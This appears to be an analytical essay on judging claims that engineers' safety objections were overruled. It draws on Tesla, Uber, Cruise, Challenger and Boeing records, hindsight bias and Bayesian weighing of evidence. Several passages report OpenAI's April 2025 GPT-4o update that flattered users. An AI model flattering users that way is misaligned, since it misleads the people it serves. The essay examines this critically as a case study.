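Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* counts nearly 4,000 Tesla driver assistance reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and finds that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Electrek uses the details that remain visible (city, month, vehicle model, speed and time) to match the reports to local news stories.

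Electrek matched one report to a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. Police said a Tesla's driver lost control at about 8:31am and crossed the median of Route 55, and that the car hit an SUV and killed its driver, Phillip Eastman. Tesla reports times in UTC, so the matching report should show about 12:31. Electrek also checks the city, the vehicle and the fatal outcome, and that no other crash that month fits. The matching report lists a 2021 Model Y and marks the automation "Verified Engaged", which no news story had mentioned.

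This information is new but limited. Under NHTSA's definition, the system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and a car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in that time. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The headline *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) therefore goes further than the form supports. The system may have been steering when the car left the road, or the driver may have switched it off seconds earlier. The narrative might show which happened, and the software version would show whether the car had a fault that Tesla already knew about.

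Tesla argues for withholding these fields because competitors could use them to work out how well each version performs, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the data. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the March 2026 ruling, in which a federal judge largely accepted Tesla's argument for the narratives and software versions, partly because NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's confidentiality requests and Tesla had come to rely on this. The judge was not convinced that releasing Tesla's operating conditions would harm the company, and wanted more information about privacy before deciding on exact crash locations. The judge also found that NHTSA had failed to justify withholding other manufacturers' data.

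In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives for its automated driving crashes, which it had previously withheld. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, concluded that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found a few of them concerning. Redaction is therefore not evidence of guilt, but the release makes it harder to justify keeping the driver assistance narratives secret.

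The reports also miss some crashes and arrive late for others. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a driver assistance crash if its only listed consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change. NHTSA replies in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews. In August 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's questions suggest that the delays may have had a technical cause, because some of Tesla's data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended.

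### Lawsuits

In the discovery stage of a civil suit, before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath in depositions. In federal court a company normally has 30 days to respond to a request for documents, and a deposition lasts up to seven hours, but disputes prolong the process. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case spent well over a year trying to get the crash data, and the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

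A deposition is the only way for someone hostile to the company to question its engineers at length. Ashok Elluswamy made his admission about the 2016 video in a deposition, in a lawsuit over the Mountain View crash that killed the driver, Walter Huang. But the lawyers ask only about what bears on their case, and a witness may be recalling events from years before.

Much of what discovery produces never becomes public. A judge can issue a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers read a company's confidential documents but not share them. The public sees only what reaches the open court file or the courtroom. A settlement can end the process. Tesla settled the Huang case just before trial in 2024, and Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, long before their lawyers could have questioned an engineer under oath.

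Legal privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them. A company can withhold an engineer's email asking its lawyers about a braking fault, but the engineer must still answer questions about the fault. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is claiming privilege for records that don't qualify. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to copy lawyers into ordinary business emails to keep the emails from investigators. Google denied this.

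Outside a lawsuit or an investigation, a company may usually delete chats on whatever schedule it likes. In March 2023, the month Google launched Bard, a federal judge in an antitrust case found that the company had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which its system deleted after 24 hours. If a company destroys messages to keep them out of a lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, but the penalty for carelessness is milder.

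### Reviews and leaks

After a scandal, a company may hire a law firm to investigate. The firm can search internal messages and interview employees. The company can order current employees to cooperate, but the firm can't compel former ones. These investigations are usually faster than those by a regulator or a court. Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise, for example, took about three months.

The company decides what to publish. Cruise released a long report with redactions. OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's 2024 review of the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, so readers can't check whether the documents support the summary.

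A leak can come out within days, and it may contain what a company would most resist releasing. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's test cars reached the public nine months after the crash and almost a year before the NTSB's final report. But nobody can compel a leak, and the leaker chooses what to pass on, so a leaked email can prove that someone gave a warning without showing the reply.

### Securities filings and AI laws

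Companies with publicly traded shares in the US must file quarterly and annual reports, and must disclose certain major events within four business days. Lawyers write these filings to tell investors about risks and to protect the company from lawsuits, so the filings rarely mention disputes among engineers. They are more useful for learning that other records exist. In January 2023, for example, Tesla disclosed that the Justice Department had asked it for documents about Autopilot and FSD. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same duties if they sold shares to the public.

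No agency investigates AI models the way the NTSB investigates crashes, so outsiders know less about disputes inside the labs. State laws have begun to require some records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets but must say why and keep the unredacted text for five years. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which doesn't have to release the report. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

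California defines such incidents narrowly, focusing on catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control, so the ChatGPT update that flattered users would almost certainly not have qualified. An engineer's objection is unlikely to appear in a published framework, but an outsider can at least compare what a company promised to do before a release with what it did.

| Record | When someone makes it | Who can compel it | How complete it is | Typical bias |
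|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, change approvals, hazard logs | Before release | NTSB, NHTSA, courts | Good on what changed, often thin on why | Authors play down doubts to get approval |
| Test reports | Before release | NTSB, NHTSA, courts | Good for the situations tested | Someone chose the situations |
| Safety case | Just before release | NTSB, NHTSA, courts | Broad | It exists to justify the release |
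| Emails and chats | During the dispute | NTSB, NHTSA, courts, if they still exist | Fragments | Haste, venting, jokes |
| Resignation letter | After the dispute | Mainly courts | One person's view | Grievance |
| NTSB docket | Usually 12 to 24 months after a crash | NTSB subpoena | Strong on cause, weak on motive | Company staff help explain their own system |
| Answers to NHTSA | Weeks or months after the letter | NHTSA, with daily fines | Much fuller for the agency than for the public | Lawyers answer narrowly |
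| Crash report | Within five days of hearing of a serious crash | NHTSA, with daily fines | Few details if the company redacts | The company describes its own crash |
| Deposition | Often years later | Courts | Only what the lawyers ask | Faded memory, careful preparation |
| Commissioned review | Months later | The NTSB, from a party to its investigation | Whatever the company publishes | The company is the client |
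| Leak | Any time | Nobody | Whatever the leaker had and chose | The leaker's side of the dispute |
| Securities filing | Quarterly, yearly and after major events | Securities regulator | Very little engineering | Written to limit liability |
| AI framework or incident report | Before release, or within days of an incident | State law | Redacted, or held by the state | The company describes its own safeguards |

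## How can an outsider judge a claim that engineers were overruled?

Someone with no power to demand documents usually starts from a headline. The one on WhichCar's *Tesla*, a 2023 article from an Australian motoring site, reads in part "Musk overruled engineers on removing safety tech". Nobody can check that as it stands, because it leaves out what the engineers told Musk, when they told him and why he refused. A reader can get further in four steps:

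1. Rewrite the claim so that it covers all five elements of an override.
2. Grade the evidence for each element separately.
3. List the other explanations that fit the same facts.
4. Name a record that would look different depending on which explanation is right.

The rewritten claim is that before May 2021, engineers who knew Tesla's cameras told Musk that the cars would miss hazards in rain or bright sun without radar, and that he removed the radar anyway to save money. Each part needs its own evidence. Musk's messages from May 2021 are good evidence of the technical reason he gave, but they don't show whether any engineer had warned him.

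The usual alternatives to a claim that engineers were overruled are that the engineers disagreed among themselves, that the company openly accepted the risk, or that a warning never reached the top. For Tesla's radar, the main alternative is that Musk sincerely thought it made the cars worse. The order of events might help decide between that and cost-cutting, but proof that radar was expensive wouldn't, because both sides agree that it cost money. Cost becomes the likelier reason if Tesla told its purchasing staff to drop the part before anyone had tested cars without it, while Musk's explanation becomes likelier if good test results came first.

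### Grading the evidence

A record made at the time is better evidence than a memory. Robbie Miller wrote his email about Uber's test cars before the crash, so he could not have adjusted it to fit what happened. But such a record proves only what somebody said at the time. The Uber engineers who suppressed hard braking gave a safety reason by email, and people sometimes write emails to have a respectable reason on file.

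A first-hand account is stronger evidence than a relayed one, but it is often unclear from an article which kind it is reporting. The Washington Post attributed its account of the radar dispute to "former employees with knowledge of his reaction" (quoted in the blog Observational Epidemiology, 2023). That description fits both someone who was in the room with Musk and someone who heard about his reaction from a colleague.

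Sworn testimony is better evidence than an interview, but the complaint that opens a lawsuit isn't testimony. It is usually unsworn, and the defendant hasn't answered it yet. *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* (Richman, 2026) reports that Javier Medrano, the test manager whom Tesla fired in Houston, alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects". *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* (Kenney, 2026) reports his allegation that overworked operators had to run unsafe tests around the clock. Both articles describe the same complaint, so they amount to one man's unsworn account.

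Medrano also has a stake, because he lost his job and is suing. That is a reason to look for confirmation but not to dismiss him, since few people were better placed to know how many operators each manager supervised. An admission against the speaker's interests, such as OpenAI's about the April 2025 update, needs less confirmation.

Andrej Karpathy's account is harder to grade. He ran AI at Tesla when it dropped radar, and he went on defending the decision after he left in 2022. *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (Templeton, 2022) summarises his reasons. Karpathy spoke under his own name, with first-hand knowledge, and no longer worked for Musk. But he was defending his own work, and InsideEVs reported that he had argued publicly for cameras alone around the time of the change. His account is useful on motive because he gives cost as a reason but ranks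 it below complexity.

### When many articles share one source

A claim that appears in many articles may come from only one investigation. The New York Times investigation of December 2021 was soon repeated in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Pushed Autopilot Over Tesla Engineers' Objections, Report Says*, Techdirt's *Report Showcases How Elon Musk Undermined His Own Engineers*, InsideHook's *A New York Times Exposé Pulls Back the Curtain* and Raw Story's *Elon Musk's autopilot system is 'fundamentally flawed'*, as well as by MotorBiscuit and The Drive. In 2023, Autoblog (2023), CarExpert, Futurism, Carscoops, Gizmodo, CarAdvice and others repeated The Washington Post's account of the radar decision. Dozens of articles like these would still amount to two investigations, and those two may not be independent, since both newspapers relied on anonymous people who had worked at Tesla, and some may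 have talked to both.

Claims also tend to get stronger as other outlets repeat them. The Post wrote that "some" Tesla engineers were aghast. Carscoops changed this to "plenty of Tesla engineers", and Futurism wrote that Musk acted against the "warnings and wishes of Tesla's engineers", as if they had all agreed. The Post reported from interviews that removing radar led to more crashes, and Autoblog stated this as fact. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the Times had revealed that Musk's rejection of radar and lidar put aesthetics ahead of safety. In the Times's story, the dispute about looks concerned a rubber seal over a radar that Tesla was keeping.

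Most of the rewrites also mention that the Times interviewed 19 people, which makes it sound as though all 19 backed every claim. In the full text, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, two people described the rubber seal, three described the argument over the name "Autopilot", and four said Musk had questioned the cost of radar.

Accounts of the warnings before OpenAI's flattering update also differ. OpenAI wrote that it had weighed some testers' feeling that the model was "slightly off", and says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. FXStreet (2025) reported that "OpenAI says it ignored the concerns of its expert testers". The Decoder, relaying a later New York Times investigation, writes that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned against the release because it found the model too "sycophantic". Either later accounts exaggerated the warning or OpenAI played it down,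 and the team's messages from that week would show which.

An outsider can trace a claim to its source by looking for the words "according to", checking whether the quotations and figures are identical across articles, and then reading the original. Some articles don't name a source. Electrek wrote in 2025 that Tesla's engineers "reportedly" tried to change Musk's mind and that he overruled them, but it didn't say who had reported this.

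Readers are bad at allowing for reports that rely on the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people made-up news articles about Japan's economy. Some read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones, each citing a different expert. Others read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A comparison group read only one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, people whose optimistic articles cited four experts were 15 points more confident than the comparison group that the economy would improve. People whose optimistic articles all cited one expert were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference could easily be chance. Ignorance of the repetition doesn't explain why the results were so close, since most readers could identify which experts the articles had cited.

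UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a partial remedy that psychologists in Australia found. When they told people that the sources had used different data and methods, people gave the sources' agreement more weight than repetition. A reader of articles about an engineering dispute can likewise ask how each writer knows what they report.

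### Hindsight and outcome bias

Nearly every claim that engineers were overruled surfaces after something has gone wrong, so hindsight bias distorts how people judge it. An event seems more predictable once we know that it happened. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked them what odds others, not knowing the ending, would have given it. Their answers were higher than the odds that people who didn't know the ending actually gave.

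People judge a decision more harshly when it ends badly, even if they know exactly what the odds were. This is called outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it with 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

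Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Students rated the successful decision higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed one higher in only 9%. The experiment probably understated the bias, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Even the 44 participants who said the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

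In these experiments the readers knew everything the physician knew, but an outsider looking at Uber or Tesla doesn't know everything the decision-makers knew. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can then be fair evidence about what a decision-maker knew, especially if that person has a motive to mislead. A crash is therefore a good reason to look for an earlier warning, but it doesn't prove that anyone gave one.

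Describing the decision without its outcome helps an outsider avoid hindsight. Uber's failure to alert the operator while the car held off braking would look careless even if the car had never hit anybody. OpenAI's remark that "Looking back, the qualitative assessments were hinting at something important" may owe more to hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well. If they were uneasy every time, their doubts in April carried little information.

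As Baron and Hershey remark, people rarely hold inquiries into decisions that turned out well, so we have almost no record of the objections that managers rejected when no harm followed.

### Why some dissent proves little

Large engineering projects nearly always involve disagreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a nearly year-long debate at Tesla over whether a planned robotaxi should have a steering wheel and pedals. Most of Musk's engineers wanted them, but Tesla's Cybercab has neither. If one ever has a serious crash, a reporter could truthfully write that most of the engineers had preferred the "safer" option. But much of the risk that option reduced was commercial, because regulators might not approve a car without the usual controls. The engineers also had a more realistic idea of how long the self-driving software would take.

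Uber's self-driving unit had about 1,100 people, according to Business Insider. Suppose that for any given decision, even a good one, each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.995^1100 ≈ 99.6%.

Finding an engineer who objected is almost no evidence that the decision was bad. It is more informative to learn what share of the people who worked on the component in dispute objected, and whether they gave a testable reason.

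### Who talks, and who holds the documents

The people who speak to reporters are not a random sample. Suppose that 110 of those 1,100 employees are unhappy and that one in five of them would talk, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. A reporter who reached everyone willing to talk would have 22 unhappy sources and about 10 contented ones, so roughly 70% of the interviews would come from the unhappy tenth of the staff.

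All seven people whom Business Insider interviewed about Uber's unit called its culture toxic, but the unit had 1,100 people. A document from the other side of the dispute helps show how common such complaints were. In a September 2018 meeting, Jon Thomason, the head of software, told other leaders, "We repeatedly hear that ATG is not a fun place to work", and called this feedback baffling. He had no reason to exaggerate the complaints, so they were probably common. It is also a good sign when a reporter has found people who disagree with the main story, as the Times did when it quoted insiders saying that some engineers supported Musk on cameras.

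Selection bias also works in the company's favour. Current employees who want to keep their jobs have a reason to stay quiet or praise the product, and the company chooses whom to offer reporters for interviews.

The company also holds most of the documents, so the lack of a published objection from an engineer is poor evidence that nobody objected. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator had demanded every relevant email and found no objection. But a missing document needn't be a sign of guilt. In the case over the Key Largo crash, the judge was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld crash data, although the headline of Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which relies on an Electrek article, refers to data that Tesla "Tried To Hide From A Court".

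A company can also publish a document that clears it. Tesla could release the results of any tests it ran before it dropped radar, but does not appear to have done so. This is only slight evidence against Tesla, because carmakers hide even good test results from competitors.

### Combining the evidence

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to combine evidence of different strengths. They start with the odds they would give the claim before looking at the evidence, then multiply those odds by a factor for each item of evidence. The factor is how many times more likely that item would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The numbers below are invented.

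Say the odds that a company overrode its engineers start at 1 to 3, or 25%. An anonymous former employee says it did, which gets a factor of only 2, since unhappy people say such things about blameless companies too. A contemporaneous document records the objection and the refusal, and gets a factor of 5. There is also a record from the time of a technical reason for the decision. That is what we would expect if the decision was a technical one, but a company with a commercial motive might write down a technical reason as well, so the factor is 0.5 rather than something close to zero. The result is

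1/3 × 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 5/3,

which is odds of 5 to 3, or about 63%.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the items of evidence are independent. If the former employee leaked the document and the testimony repeats its contents, only the document counts, and the odds fall to 5 to 6, or about 45%. If no reporter has seen the document and the former employee just described it, the testimony is the only evidence. Its factor is 2, so the probability falls back to 25%.

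Counting copied articles as separate evidence causes an even larger error. A reader who treats ten rewrites of one investigation as ten witnesses in effect doubles the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024. That alone would raise odds of 1 to 3 to about 341 to 1, a probability of more than 99%, when the only source is one anonymous person.

The result also depends on the starting odds. With the same evidence, someone who began at even odds would end at 83%, and someone who began at 1 to 9 would end at 36%. Nobody knows the right starting odds for these disputes, and the factors are guesses too. Two people who disagree can still use the calculation to find out whether they differ about the document, the witness or companies in general.

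### Four cases compared

In the table, "established" means a reliable record shows the element, or the company has admitted it. "Supported" means good evidence points to it but leaves a gap. "Alleged" means it rests on one side's account, unnamed people or inference from timing. "Unknown" means no published evidence settles it. The Cruise entries concern its decision to keep its cars on the road after the October 2023 crash, when a pause would have interrupted its expansion.

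| Element | Tesla's radar | Uber's braking | Cruise's expansion | April 2025 GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific objection by someone with relevant knowledge | Supported: two newspapers report it, from anonymous sources | Unknown: the reported alarm was about ride targets | Supported: staff named a fault, but asked rather than objected | Alleged: OpenAI admits only to a vague doubt |
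| Made before the decision | Alleged: only the Post gives the timing | Unknown: no objection to date | Established: Cruise's own review gives the time | Established: OpenAI says so |
| Decision-maker knew | Alleged: no named witness or message | Unknown: nobody is known to have told a manager | Established: the review names the leaders who decided | Established: OpenAI says it weighed the doubts |
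| Decision-maker refused | Supported: the radar went, but only the Post describes a refusal | Unknown: no refusal on record | Established: the cars kept driving | Established: OpenAI launched anyway |
| Commercial reason | Supported: cost was one reason, perhaps not the main one | Alleged: the timing suggests it, the engineers' email doesn't | Unknown: the recorded reason is the safety record | Supported: return visits counted, but user ratings also measure quality |

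Averaging these grades would be a mistake, because a claim of an override fails if any one element fails. The Cruise case has three elements marked "established" but no evidence of a commercial motive for that decision.

None of the four has an established commercial reason, which may be partly because people are less likely to write down commercial reasons than technical faults. An engineer has to spell out a fault for anyone to fix it, but nobody needs to write that the launch date matters when everyone in the meeting knows it.

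## Why do some organisations act on safety objections while others ignore them?

The published accounts of Tesla, Uber and Cruise seldom show what happened between an engineer's warning and a manager's decision. The record of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch shows this almost minute by minute, because a presidential commission questioned most of the main participants within weeks.

### The night before the launch

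At 8:45pm on 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol began a conference call with NASA managers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of Thiokol's booster rockets. The forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. Robert Lund, the head of engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

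NASA's managers disagreed with the contractor's advice not to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against it, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). When asked to quantify his concern, Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, said he couldn't. The flight at 53°F had left the most soot behind the first ring, but a flight at 75°F had left some too, so NASA's managers doubted that cold was the cause.

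Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he realised he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried once more to persuade them, using photographs of the soot. Four managers, including Lund, who had been told to put on his "management hat", then decided among themselves. Back on the call, one of them read out the case for launching, which was that the temperature data were inconclusive, that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that a second ring would seal if the first failed. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

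Thiokol's managers came closer to overriding a safety objection than anyone at Tesla, Uber or Cruise. The objection was specific and in writing, and the managers had just heard it in person when they rejected it. The Rogers Commission concluded that they had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Even here the motive is an inference, since Jerald Mason, the most senior of the four managers, said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him.

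Nobody told the NASA officials with the final say on launching Challenger that engineers had objected. Late on the night before the launch, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, phoned the head of the shuttle programme to say that bad weather might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, which he considered an issue already resolved at his level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the objections.

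### Schedule pressure or habit?

The Commission emphasised the pressure to launch. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986, and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Some contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. The Commission wrote that the need to launch on time for customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, it said that the country's reliance on the shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

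The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct but changed her mind. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage that the design was not supposed to allow. After each flight with eroded O-rings, they analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again, and the next flight's damage then looked normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

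These explanations overlap, since Vaughan agrees that NASA was under pressure to keep costs down and launch on time. She disputes that managers knew they were gambling and broke rules to do it. If they had, the archive should contain records of broken rules and of earlier objections from engineers that managers dismissed.

In 1985 NASA put a "launch constraint" on the shuttle's boosters because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission treated this as ignoring a safety rule, but Vaughan found that NASA's rules allowed signed waivers after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked one commissioner, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves judged O-ring erosion acceptable in their analyses for earlier flights.

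She also found that, of the 15 working engineers on the call, the Commission took testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that only the managers in the Utah room had spoken in favour of launching, though he conceded that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years before the launch, but less so for the night of the decision. The engineers did not regard 26°F as normal. They objected, and their managers agreed with them until the customer complained. Vaughan argues that the same culture produced the final decision, because everyone followed the usual rules for technical arguments and for deferring to managers. When Boisjoly read her draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because he and Thompson had resisted for hours.

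Better analysis might have won the argument without anyone being braver. The Commission later compared every flight's O-ring temperature with its damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

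That night, the two sides argued mainly about two damaged flights. Nobody presented the undamaged warm flights, which would have made the pattern obvious.

### Drifting towards the boundary

If Vaughan is even partly right, removing a deadline isn't enough to make an organisation safe. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explains why people with good intentions might drift towards an accident. He pictures work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the company, crossing another gives the staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

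Managers ask for efficiency to keep the organisation financially viable, and workers find easier ways to do the job to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures push work towards the limit of what is safe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the cheaper and easier ones persist.

Backup protections hide the drift because weakening one of several defences usually has no visible effect, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. The people who weaken them may also work in different departments. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Staff responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers and timetables had each made savings that were sensible within their own area, but together these left the ship unstable and its crew rushed.

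In its test programme, Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, cut the crew to one person and suppressed hard braking. Each decision had a defensible reason, but together they left one distracted person as the last defence against a crash.

The model is less useful for prediction, because Rasmussen gives no way to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary, and almost any accident looks like drift afterwards. But his advice doesn't depend on such a measurement. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin over time, and thought a safety campaign would work only for as long as managers kept it up. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. A chart of O-ring damage against temperature would have shown Thiokol and NASA where the boundary was.

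### Whether people dare to speak up

Someone who notices the drift still has to speak up. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard management researcher, studies what she calls psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In an earlier hospital study, she found that some nursing teams discussed drug errors openly while others hid them. One nurse told her, "You get put on trial!"

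Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tested the idea at an office-furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. She sent a survey to 496 people in 53 teams, and 427 people in 51 teams answered. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and how often their team sought feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods, which she called learning behaviour. Separately, two or three managers who used each team's work rated its learning and performance.

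Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That figure is probably too high, because the same people answered both sets of questions and a cheerful team might give high marks to everything. The correlation with the outside managers' ratings was 0.60 for learning, which is still strong, and 0.47 for performance. Teams also felt safer if their leader coached them and if they had the resources and information they needed.

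The study can't establish whether psychological safety or good performance came first, since a team that performs well may feel safe as a result. Admitting a mistake to colleagues is also much easier than telling a customer to cancel a launch. Psychological safety helps people get their objections heard, but the organisation also needs a reason to act on them. Thiokol's engineers did speak up. Hardy testified that nobody on the call was "in any way restrained" from making a point, and that seems to be true up to the caucus. The engineers fell silent after their own managers had overruled them, and NASA took their silence for agreement.

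### Boeing's delegated safety work

The best-measured example of engineers whose job is to object is at Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the US, but lets some Boeing employees do part of the work on its behalf. They must refuse approval if a design or aircraft does not meet the requirements, although Boeing pays them and needs the approval.

In November 2016, while seeking certification for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee. Boeing had these figures almost two years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The survey measured what people felt, so it doesn't establish that anyone approved an unsafe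 design under pressure.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, describes a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and everyone else. Boeing's procedures matched international standards on paper, but they were so complex and changed so often that they confused employees. Interviewees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

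By then Boeing had reorganised the delegated staff to protect them from interference. The panel judged the new arrangement better but said managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do", Aerospace Testing International reported. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee overseeing the FAA, had said in April 2024 that interference was still occurring, according to a statement from her office.

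In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for several violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the delegated staff to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although that person had found that the aircraft did not comply with standards. In its announcement, the FAA did not say whether the person gave in. If the allegation is right, the pressure was explicitly about a date, which is rare in these disputes.

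No large AI lab appears to have published a comparable survey of its staff. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven AI companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index compares documents, and Boeing's documents also looked good. The Anthropic and OpenAI insiders who voiced fears about unreleased models in November 2026 may not be typical. An anonymous staff survey using Boeing's two questions just before a major release would be far more informative.

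### What gives an objection force

Companies can set rules in advance so that an objection doesn't depend on one person's courage. The evidence for these rules comes mostly from individual cases, because researchers can't randomly assign safety departments to companies.

A head of safety who works outside the product line can raise a problem without asking permission from the person whose deadline it threatens. Uber's self-driving unit had nobody in that position. NASA created such a post after Challenger, reporting directly to the head of the agency. But after the shuttle Columbia broke apart on re-entry in February 2003, killing seven people, investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. A separate reporting line therefore gives safety staff only weak independence if the product's budget pays for their work. Safety staff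 also depend on engineers for information. Vaughan notes that outside safety regulators never heard about a problem unless NASA's engineers classed it as serious.

Authority to stop a launch can work very well. The same booster engineers who lost the argument over Challenger had earlier won a two-month delay to another launch. Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, since Hardy had said he wouldn't launch without its approval. The veto failed because it belonged to managers who also had to keep the customer happy. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint on the boosters and waived it, and the officials above him didn't know about either. A company that wants its engineers to have a veto should give it to someone who doesn't manage the customer relationship, and require a second person to agree before anyone lifts it.

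A right to stop work is also useless if people feel they can't use it. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that when he said the military would stop for less, the programme head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. Investigators did not link the factory's problems to the crashes, so Pierson's warning is better evidence of Boeing's priorities than of why the aircraft crashed.

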